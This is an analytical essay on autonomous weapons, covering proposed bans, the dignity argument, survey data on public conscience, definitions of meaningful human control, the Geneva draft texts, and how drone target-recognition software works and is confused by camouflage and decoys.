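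An enemy that ignores a rule on autonomous weapons gains an advantage only if breaking the rule makes its weapons work better. Autonomy probably does help over the last few hundred metres of an attack when signals are jammed, and a person can still choose the target beforehand. There is little public evidence that letting weapons find their own targets gives an advantage. Russia may use its Lancet drones that way, but the Financial Times calls the degree of human involvement unclear. An army gains little over an enemy that checks its targets first if its own drones strike the wrong oil terminal. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a senior US special operations officer with a similar worry, who warned that troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

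An enemy's conduct does not change what the law requires. Britain said in its 2024 submission to the United Nations that humanitarian law allows no waivers or exemptions. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that Britain has made no specific commitment against removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put heavy pressure on the rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

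The adversary argument makes a reasonable case for research and for keeping an option in reserve. A navy that expects to face swarms too fast for any crew to handle would be foolish not to prepare for them. Carns's exception is wider than that, since "when required" could describe one ship under attack or an entire front where the radios have failed, and he did not say in the interview which he meant. The written policy remains in place for now. In December, UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* relayed a parliamentary answer in which another defence minister, Luke Pollard, said that Britain would seek the military benefits of autonomous weapons while keeping people involved whenever a weapon detects, selects and engages a target.

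## The case for a ban

Britain's promise to keep people involved is only a policy, so a later minister could drop it. Campaigners want a treaty that bans at least some autonomous weapons outright, though they disagree about which ones.

### What a ban would cover

The widest proposal is a ban on every fully autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made much of the early case for it, arguing that such weapons would lack the human qualities needed to follow the laws of war. The robotics site Robohub quotes a recommendation that all states sign a binding treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in 2013 to campaign for a ban.

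Scientists joined the push for a ban in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with more than 22,000 other people. Because the letter specified "offensive" weapons, the ban could still allow defensive ones, such as guns that shoot down missiles.

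The Holy See objects to lethal autonomous weapons on moral grounds. In 2024 Pope Francis called for a ban on them, telling G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Jaura (2026) reports in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* that the 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* demands strict ethical limits on military AI.

A narrower proposal would ban only autonomous weapons that target people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", as quoted in Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants this ban, as part of a two-tier treaty that would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain, and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch and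 Stop Killer Robots have since moved towards the same combination of bans and restrictions.

The differences are easiest to see with particular weapons.

| What the treaty bans | Phalanx gun firing at missiles | Harpy attacking radars | Drone with a target profile for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons, as the US defines them | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Weapons that target people | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
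| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the design and the place |

A ban on targeting people would not stop autonomous weapons from killing them. The Harpy, for example, targets radars, but its attack can kill the radar's crew. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark points out that the Harpy apparently can't abort its dive if someone approaches the radar.

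The scope of the widest ban also depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch has defined them as weapons that fire without meaningful human control, which might allow the Phalanx. Britain's definition long required a machine that understands "higher-level intent". A ban in those terms would probably have forbidden nothing any army owned, so a government could have supported it without giving up any weapons.

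Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks there are options besides a ban and doing nothing. His research with a colleague suggests that officials are considering many kinds of rules, some of them not legally binding.

### The argument from dignity

Most of these proposals draw on the claim that being killed by a machine's choice is a wrong in itself. Two writers did most to develop it. Christof Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when he brought the weapons before the Human Rights Council in 2013. Peter Asaro is a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

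1. Nobody may kill a person unless a moral agent, someone who grasps what it means to take a life, has judged that this killing is justified.
2. A machine is not a moral agent.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being has made that judgement about that person.
4. So the killing wrongs the victim, however accurate the weapon is.

The demand for human judgement comes mainly from Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He holds that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the power to initiate lethal force unless humans determine the legitimacy of that force "in each and every case". His reasoning is partly legal, because the rules of war need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, which can be written out in full. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, a civilian's status as a lawful target depends on whether the person's act does enough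 military harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Asaro thinks the law presupposes a human being who weighs such things.

On the second premise, Stop Killer Robots' *In memoriam Christof Heyns* (2021) quotes Heyns's remark that machines "lack morality and mortality". A machine can apply a rule about killing without understanding what death is. Symons's *Banning killer robots* quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who argues that an algorithm would turn lives into numerical values and reduce its targets, including soldiers, to objects. Enemark argues that soldiers sometimes show mercy by sparing an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill, and that a machine that only follows rules cannot do this.

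The third premise is about how people use the weapon. In the orchard case, the commander judged that any self-propelled howitzer in a certain block of farmland was worth destroying. She knew that its crew might die, but not who they were or how many. If she had used a target profile for people, she would have let the weapon select which individuals to kill by a heat signature or the outline of a rifle.

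*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) bases its case against full autonomy on the rights to life and dignity. Heyns argues that killing without human deliberation violates the right to life because it is arbitrary and because there may be nobody to hold responsible for errors (the responsibility gap). He argues that it violates the right to dignity because the victim has no human enemy to appeal to. He thinks it also harms the dignity of the people in whose name the army kills, since they give up the chance to act morally. Heyns would forbid full autonomy even if autonomous weapons came to aim better than people and could save many lives.

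### Shells, mines and better aim

One objection to the dignity argument is that killing people with ordinary weapons shows them no more respect. A gunner 15 kilometres away doesn't know whom his shell will kill. If dignity requires a judgement about every victim, most artillery fire in modern war violates it. Landmines violate it more clearly, since a footstep sets them off.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least chose this place at this moment. But a commander who launches munitions into a marked block for 40 minutes has also chosen a place and a time, only less exactly. If that is the difference, the argument supports tight limits on area and duration better than it supports a complete ban. Defenders could instead accept that mines are wrong for the same reason. Most states have given up anti-personnel mines by treaty, though mainly because mines keep killing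 civilians long after a war.

Unlike a shell, which kills whoever is there, a weapon with a target profile for people sorts them into those it will attack and those it won't. Being sorted by software may well be degrading, but it also spares some people whom a shell would have killed.

One objection to the dignity argument concerns accuracy. If weapons directed by people killed ten civilians in every 100 strikes and autonomous ones killed six, a family living near the front would have good reason to prefer the autonomous weapons, even without knowing whether it would be among those saved. If dignity is the victim's right, it's odd to protect it with a rule that the likely victims would reject.

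Asaro's version partly avoids this problem, because the duty he describes belongs to the killer and a victim's preference wouldn't cancel it. Following it would still mean four more deaths per 100 strikes in the example. Sharkey's more practical reply is that better sensors and software can inform a human commander, so an army could often have the improved accuracy and keep the human decision. The objection from accuracy is therefore strongest where removing the person itself saves lives, as when a radio link fails or a ship has seconds to react.

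Other critics complain that the dignity argument is unclear. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Pop reviews the dignity claims of Asaro, Heyns and Human Rights Watch and finds that campaigners seldom explain what dignity means or why a machine's choice would violate it. If dignity means the power to direct one's own life, any weapon violates it. Lim adds in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what has to be proved. Even the philosopher Sparrow, who thinks there are grounds to demand a prohibition, concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the idea of weapons "evil in themselves" has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed.

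### How much weight dignity can bear

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban but doubts the argument for it based on dignity. She accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways. They leave killing to something that can't value a life, and fear of them could damage the lives of whole communities. But chemical weapons and remotely operated drones can also cause extreme suffering or dread, so most of these harms aren't unique to autonomous weapons.

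Sharkey's other worry is that people mean different things by "dignity". Some treat it as a worth that nobody can lose, and others as something that humiliation takes away. Some call it a right, others the basis of all rights. In 2018 the president of KAIST, a South Korean university facing a boycott by AI researchers, promised to do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Sharkey notes that it was unclear what else this ruled out.

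She concludes that dignity works as a rallying cry and as one argument among several, but that campaigners shouldn't rely on it alone. This seems right, at least for a ban on all autonomous weapons, since an attack on an unattended radar doesn't reduce anybody to data. The argument is much stronger for a ban on weapons that target people, because their software does reduce people to data, as Heyns and Docherty describe.

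### What better machines would change

Sharkey thinks the most convincing reason for a ban is that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters and lack the understanding to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. She sees no good reason to expect that to change. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer argue instead that campaigners should put dignity first, because if they condemn the weapons as indiscriminate, the weapons become acceptable once they can tell civilians from fighters.

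This disagreement follows a distinction the Red Cross draws. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) quotes it as separating objections based on "the limits of technology" from ethical objections that don't depend on technology. Human Rights Watch's claim that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter depends on the technology, and engineers could in principle prove it wrong. The case against unpredictable weapons also depends on the technology, because better testing or a simpler design could make a given weapon predictable.

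Asaro's claim that killing requires a moral agent's judgement doesn't depend on what technology can do, so no test result could refute it. The claim that machines aren't moral agents could in theory become false, but not through more accurate target recognition. Whether a human has judged a particular attack depends partly on the weapon and partly on how tightly the commander's orders restrict it.

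Opponents can test Sharkey's argument, but it may stop applying as machines improve. Rosert and Sauer's would still hold, but accepting it would require governments to give up a weapon that might save lives for the sake of dignity, a concept philosophers disagree about. A treaty limited to weapons that target people would be easier to defend on both grounds, because current machines are worst at judging people's status and intentions, and the dignity at stake is people's.

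### Weapons that need no crew

Some supporters of a ban argue that autonomous weapons would spread widely because they would be cheap and easy to get. Jaura notes that people can build drones from commercial parts and copy the software that steers them, but can't obtain nuclear material in either way. The 2015 open letter compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikov rifles, which are cheap enough to turn up in almost every conflict.

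Autonomy could also let a small group attack many more targets. A remotely operated drone generally needs a pilot, so a group with ten pilots can attack about ten targets at once. If the drones need no pilots, ten people could release 1,000 of them from a few lorries and leave. A larger attack would require more money and storage, but not more willing participants. Jaura fears "thousands of cheap, disposable machines" that hunt people by target profile. Autonomous weapons would also help a government that wanted to massacre its own citizens, since it would no longer need many soldiers who might refuse.

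Poor accuracy does little to prevent the use of autonomous weapons for mass killing. An army that obeys the law can't use a drone that confuses farmers with fighters, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible can. Better technology also increases this danger, even as it weakens the objection that machines make too many mistakes.

The argument is still a forecast, and it is weakest on how far a ban could prevent the spread of these weapons. Terrorists wouldn't sign the treaty, and much of the necessary software has civilian uses. A ban could reduce the number of finished weapons that arms companies build and armies might sell, lose or leave behind. Jaura adds that treaties can stigmatise a weapon even when the major powers stay out. These effects might slow the spread, but they wouldn't stop a competent group that built its own weapons. The case for acting early, as Asaro urged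 in 2012, is stronger because governments will find it harder to withdraw weapons that their armies already depend on.

### The dictates of public conscience

Some campaigners argue that the law already forbids these weapons. They cite the Martens clause, which invokes "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would probably breach it. On this argument, public opinion is evidence of what the law requires.

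The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults from online panels, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Within each group, the human role shrank from one use to the next. The lethal use with the smallest human role was an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

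That system had the lowest average rating in every country, but the average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The same people also rated, again from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI system destroys enemy units alone | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
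|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile because people agreed strongly with the principle but, on average, weakly supported a system that seems to break it. The wording probably explains some of this, since "defence system" sounds protective and "enemy units" could mean tanks. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people's moral objections would have been more closely tied to their ratings if the question had described an attacking weapon.

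They also tested which attitudes were associated with support for military AI. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of belief in AI's benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. The figure was 0.17 for hawkishness and close to zero (−0.01) for moral opposition to lethal autonomy. In a follow-up that they had not preregistered, each standard deviation of moral opposition was associated with a 0.17-point lower rating for the fully autonomous system, and each standard deviation of belief in AI's benefits with a 0.74-point higher rating. These correlations don't show that changing one attitude would change the other.

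The averages may also overstate how acceptable people find the weapons, because across the sample those with stronger moral objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents felt unable to judge any of the six, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

The appeal to public conscience is contested partly because campaigners can cite the strong agreement with the principle, while their opponents can cite the ratings of the system. The clause doesn't specify whether polls should count, how large a majority is needed, or whether an opinion still counts if it changes when the question mentions saving lives.

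Lawyers also disagree about what the clause can do. Some read it as able to make a weapon unlawful by itself, while others think it only reminds states that custom and humane principles still apply where treaties are silent. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with new military technology, but it did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, despite decades of public horror at them. The public conscience seems to weigh less heavily against autonomous weapons than against nuclear ones, judging by a survey that included no question about machines built to hunt people.

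## The case for required human control

A treaty that banned only weapons that target people would leave the Phalanx, the Harpy and the howitzer-hunting munitions legal and put no new limits on how armies use them. Supporters of the middle position want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. In a joint paper published by the United Nations (2025), several governments call this approach widely supported. When the November 2026 review conference ended, its president described the next two years of talks in similar terms, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

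Both tiers are based on human control. The regulations would keep people in enough control of a weapon to use it lawfully and answer for the result. Weapons that no regulation could keep under that much control would be prohibited.

### The Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross proposed the best-known version of this requirement in 2021 and again urged states to adopt it on the day the review conference ended, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The proposal has two prohibitions and a set of limits.

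The ICRC (2026) repeats one prohibition in its current position paper that covers unpredictable weapons. A munition that kept learning in the field could fall under it, because earlier tests would no longer describe its behaviour. The case for the prohibition is mostly legal, since an attacker who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't meet the duties of distinction and proportionality.

The other prohibition covers weapons that target people. The ICRC says in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups and to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort. Its proposed clause would ban any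 autonomous weapon set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", wording also found in the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The clause applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by loading a target profile for people onto a drone designed to hunt vehicles.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits of several kinds:

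- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.
- **Duration, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to exercise judgement about a specific attack.
- **Situations:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The limit on targets excludes things that, unlike a tank, are lawful to attack only because of how somebody is using them. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

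The limit on situations would change the orchard case. A howitzer is military by nature, and five kilometres square for 40 minutes is a fairly tight limit, but a family lives 200 metres from the gun. If a treaty adopted the Red Cross's example as a firm rule, the commander could not have launched the autonomous munitions there, though she could still have used the remotely operated drone.

In 2019 the ICRC pointed out that existing autonomous weapons generally targeted only objects, mostly for defence, in places with few civilians and under human supervision. The proposal would therefore restrict a navy with Phalanx guns very little. It would mainly restrict armies that want munitions to search inhabited land by themselves, and reports from Ukraine suggest that this is no longer a small group. The ICRC also cites the treaty ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that states can act before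 a weapon is in wide use. But governments may find autonomous weapons harder to give up, because they expect much more from them than they did from blinding lasers.

### What counts as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that began using it in 2013 and is named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. The phrase shifted attention from the machine's characteristics to what people must do. Richard Moyes set out the elements of such control in a 2016 paper for the group. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the technology and where it will operate. A person should be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) urged Britain to stop refining its definition of an autonomous weapon and to describe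 the control people need over force used "in particular places and at particular points in time".

These elements don't explain what makes control meaningful. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an explanation adapted from a theory of free will, on which people control an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For a weapon, this gives two conditions.

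**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A commander may want to destroy a gun but hold fire if a child is standing beside it. A system that would attack with or without the child there doesn't track her reasons.

**Tracing** requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

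Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon. An officer who approves every strike without knowing what the software got wrong may meet them less well than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a place she knows thoroughly.

### Ten square kilometres for one hour

Suppose a commander wants to stop the shelling of a town. She sends one loitering munition over 10 square kilometres of farmland for an hour, with a target profile for self-propelled howitzers. She would want the munition to break off its attack if a family walked past the howitzer, if the crew surrendered or if her own side captured the howitzer.

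The munition can recognise a howitzer but can't respond to any of those other facts, so tracking depends on whether she can make sure they won't arise. If a scout drone has just covered the fields and her own troops are hours away, she has largely done that. Tracing is easier to satisfy. She needs to have trained with the munition, seen how it performed over similar farmland, and known that she was responsible for the launch.

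An example with invented numbers shows how quickly wrong matches can increase. In this example, every square kilometre has two civilian vehicles in the open at launch, and one more arrives each hour. The howitzer profile wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000, while a profile for army lorries wrongly matches one in five. The number of civilian vehicles the munition scans is then the area in square kilometres multiplied by the sum of two and the number of hours since launch.

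| Area | Time | Target profile | Civilian vehicles scanned | Arrived after launch | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 10 minutes | Howitzers | 2.2 | 8% | 0.002 |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | Howitzers | 30 | 33% | 0.03 |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | Howitzers | 300 | 33% | 0.3 |
| 10 km² | 24 hours | Howitzers | 260 | 92% | 0.26 |
| 100 km² | 24 hours | Howitzers | 2,600 | 92% | 2.6 |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | Army lorries | 30 | 33% | 6 |

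The original mission has about a 3 per cent chance of a false match. If munitions searched 100 square kilometres in relays for a day, the commander should expect two or three false matches. Changing the profile to lorries would cause even more, because it would multiply the original mission's expected number by 200 without changing the area or the time.

The error count also doesn't measure how far the commander's scouting goes out of date after launch. After a day, 92 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the area have arrived since launch, so her scouting could not have detected them. A larger area is harder to scout in the first place, and a drone that can check 10 square kilometres before launch may not be able to check 100.

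Control fails the tracking condition when facts that would have changed the commander's order are likely to arise and neither she nor the weapon would detect them. No single limit on time or area fits every case. A target profile for warships might meet the condition for a whole day over 100 square kilometres of empty ocean. A profile for people could fail within ten minutes over a single field, because a soldier can surrender in seconds and his outline may hardly change. A working radio link helps a great deal. If the commander gets new images every ten minutes and can call the weapon back, a day's patrol becomes more like a series of short missions.

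Tracing can fail even on the smallest mission. If a contractor changes the recognition software overnight without telling anyone at the brigade, the commander no longer understands the weapon she is launching.

The two conditions leave open how likely an unwelcome fact must be before control is lost, and which reasons count when those of the commander, the designer and the law conflict. A weapon that carried out an order to massacre a village would track its commander's reasons very well, so the "relevant" reasons have to include legal and moral ones.

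### American and Geneva wording

The Congressional Research Service notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" rules out no type of autonomous weapon. It would exclude a weapon whose design left commanders and operators no chance to exercise suitable judgement. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill puts the standard in practical terms, much as the Pentagon's directive already does. It would require a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intent, or else to stop or ask the operator before continuing. Because the limit depends on that intent, a day-long search of 100 square kilometres could comply if the commander meant to order it and the law of war allowed it.

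The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that diplomats took into the March 2026 session in Geneva, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. It prohibits their use if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also says that states "should" keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit what types of target it attacks, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it makes. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly on its own, for instance through machine learning in flight, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable itself.

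| Use of an autonomous weapon | US directive | December 2025 draft | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzers in empty farmland, 10 km², one hour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same with a farmhouse nearby | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Probably forbidden |
| Civilian buses carrying soldiers | Allowed if lawful | Against a recommended limit | Forbidden |
| Enemy soldiers | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden |
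| Any target, with effects nobody can foresee | Should fail testing | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The American standard and the draft would forbid nearly the same things, because the draft's prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The practical difference is in the recommended measures. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the draft for calling for human control without clearly prohibiting weapons that lack it. An earlier draft, from November 2024, prohibited the use of such weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

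The text that states adopted in September 2026 is weaker, though it still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions ethical considerations, design and development, or the need for predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable weapons. American policy is now broader in one respect, since the directive, reproduced in Scharre's annotated edition (2023), covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons.

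The order of the words also seems to have changed. Automatic transcripts from the United Nations suggest that the adopted phrase is "control and human judgement". A few days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had urged states to put "human" before both nouns. The new order makes it easier to argue that software can supply the control while a person supplies the judgement. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form.

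The American objection to a fixed standard of control seems to assume a stricter rule than the one in the Geneva draft. In their Lieber Institute analysis, Mako and Al-Thani explain the worry that a rigid rule could force operators to control weapons manually at all times. The draft did not require this, and a commander could meet its recommendations before launch by choosing the target type, area and time.

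### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Holland Michel thinks the word "meaningful" has held back the whole debate. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026), he writes that some people take "meaningful" control to require a hand on the trigger, while others would say an engineer exercised it by writing part of the targeting code years earlier. He adds that an army could appear to have control because it has a chain of command and an off switch, even if no one is obliged to use either.

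The law of war often relies on vague words. Proportionality depends on what harm is "excessive", and precautions depend on what is "feasible". Military lawyers can apply both terms because they have manuals, past cases and a shared sense of the clear examples. They don't yet have these for "meaningful" human control, and a list of measures is a way to start developing them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, by the lawyer Elliot Winter, argues that a weapon with all the features on the Geneva list should give humans sufficient control.

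Winter also notes that the list doesn't specify how far an operator must be able to intervene once the weapon is flying. He cites Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of expert proposals, which range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct human control "at all times". The level of intervention required matters more than the choice of adjective, because direct control at all times would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, and even a duty to stay in contact would rule out munitions that keep searching after jamming cuts the link. Winter prefers the strict end of this range. A two-tier treaty that allowed any weapon to search out of contact would need a looser requirement, with tighter limits on area and time to compensate.

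Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", by which he means present, undistracted and aware of one's own biases. His best suggestion is an interface that makes users check other sources for signs of civilians before they can approve an attack. But mindfulness looks harder to apply as a legal test than the standard it would replace, because investigators can learn from records what area a commander set and what images she had, but would struggle to prove how attentive she was.

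### Control at the design stage

People determine much of a weapon's behaviour before any commander sees it. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the target profile and set the confidence level required for a match. Raising that level could prevent more wrongful deaths than any single commander could, because it would apply to every launch. Such a decision therefore seems to count as human control.

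Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the system selects, not merely to its category. Proportionality also depends on who is near that target at the time. An engineer can set the threshold for identifying targets so that a weapon rarely mistakes a tractor for a howitzer. But the engineer doesn't know about the family in a farmhouse near one of those howitzers, and so can't judge whether destroying it is worth the danger to them.

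Control at the design stage is best seen as necessary but not enough. A designer might satisfy the tracing condition as the responsible person, which is a reason to keep Article 36's emphasis on particular places and times as well. A commander also depends on the designer, because she can't anticipate what a poorly tested weapon will do. The words that states deleted in September therefore matter, though some of their substance may have survived. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair of the talks explained that he had changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that it can be understood. An army could meet the weaker duty by providing a good manual, even if its soldiers never read it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had supported a more practical passage in the draft,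 which called for understandable interfaces and for training in what the weapon can and can't do.

### Software that only recommends

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what worries its supporters. It would not cover the rocket strike on the orchard, because people approved the target. Yet they relied on old evidence and on software that the officer may not have understood. By the standards of tracking and tracing, that strike could be worse than an autonomous attack on empty farmland.

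Negotiators tried to close part of this gap. A July 2024 draft extended the definition to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, and Article 36 (2024) supported this as a guard against bad-faith readings. The December 2025 draft has no such clause. The chair's explanation of the final text may still help. He said that a weapon's capability decides whether the definition covers it, whatever its designers intended, so a drone that can find and attack targets alone would be covered even if its maker had added an approval button. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. Drones sent after any tank in an area would therefore count as autonomous, a point the American directive leaves unclear.

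None of this covers decision-support systems such as Maven. A treaty could include them by applying the standard to every use of force, whatever equipment an army uses. Article 36 already argues that states must not permit any weapon "or practice" without meaningful human control, and Holland Michel wants his principle to cover all military AI. Such a wide rule would be harder to negotiate and write than a narrower treaty, and it would have to specify how much time and information an officer needs, which depends on how well people check a machine's advice in practice. But an army could escape a narrower treaty by having an officer click "accept" on each target, which would make the family in the farmhouse no safer.

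## Can software tell a lawful target from a civilian?

An officer who accepts a target on a screen relies on software to identify it correctly, and an autonomous weapon depends on the software completely. Recognising an object such as a tank is the easiest task. Judging whether soldiers may lawfully attack a particular person is harder, because the answer changes if he is wounded or surrenders. Weighing the civilian harm an attack would probably cause against its military advantage is harder still. Published accuracy figures mostly measure object recognition.

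### How recognition works

A drone's camera records each frame of video as a grid of numbers that represent brightness and colour, or heat if the camera is thermal. A classifier, which is a program that has learned to sort such data into categories, then assigns the grid a label. Developers train it on thousands of images that people have labelled "howitzer", "lorry" and so on, adjusting its internal settings until its output matches the labels. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. Training takes a lot of data, and the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

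The classifier gives each object it finds a label and a confidence score, say 0.87 for "howitzer". Designers or commanders set a threshold for action. If the threshold is 0.8, a decision-support system marks this object for a person to check (in the Maven Smart System it appears in a yellow box), while an autonomous weapon attacks it. With a higher threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more real howitzers. A score of 0.87 can be taken to mean that 87 out of 100 such objects are howitzers only if developers have confirmed this on scenes like the one below the drone.

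In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, describes its first trials in Somalia. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Designers can remove momentary glitches by requiring a match over many frames in a row, but this won't filter out a good decoy, which looks like a howitzer in every frame.

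The terminal guidance on many Ukrainian drones only has to follow an object that the pilot has marked, which is simpler than recognizing whether the object is a tank or a civilian van. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compares it to a camera's autofocus. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. Terminal guidance is a good example of how these systems differ, because a drone's ability to stay on a marked tank doesn't show that it could have found the tank by itself.

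### Paint, snow and debris

Classifiers do worst on things that look unlike their training images. In 2026 Russian crews began painting lorries with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes push the lorries "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of images the classifier learned from. A person can still easily recognise a striped lorry. Developers have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped lorries, and the Russians can then change the pattern. One lorry has already appeared with black and white swirls. In 2023 Russia put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, and a senior American technology official said the next year that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the aircraft as planes. Russia has also created false targets by painting the outlines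 of aircraft and submarines on empty concrete to attract missiles.

Weather and terrain can have a similar effect without anyone trying to deceive the software. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, and the software began to find Russian tanks. On small drone boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose the ship it was tracking. Retraining can fix many such failures, but only after someone notices them and collects images of what caused them.

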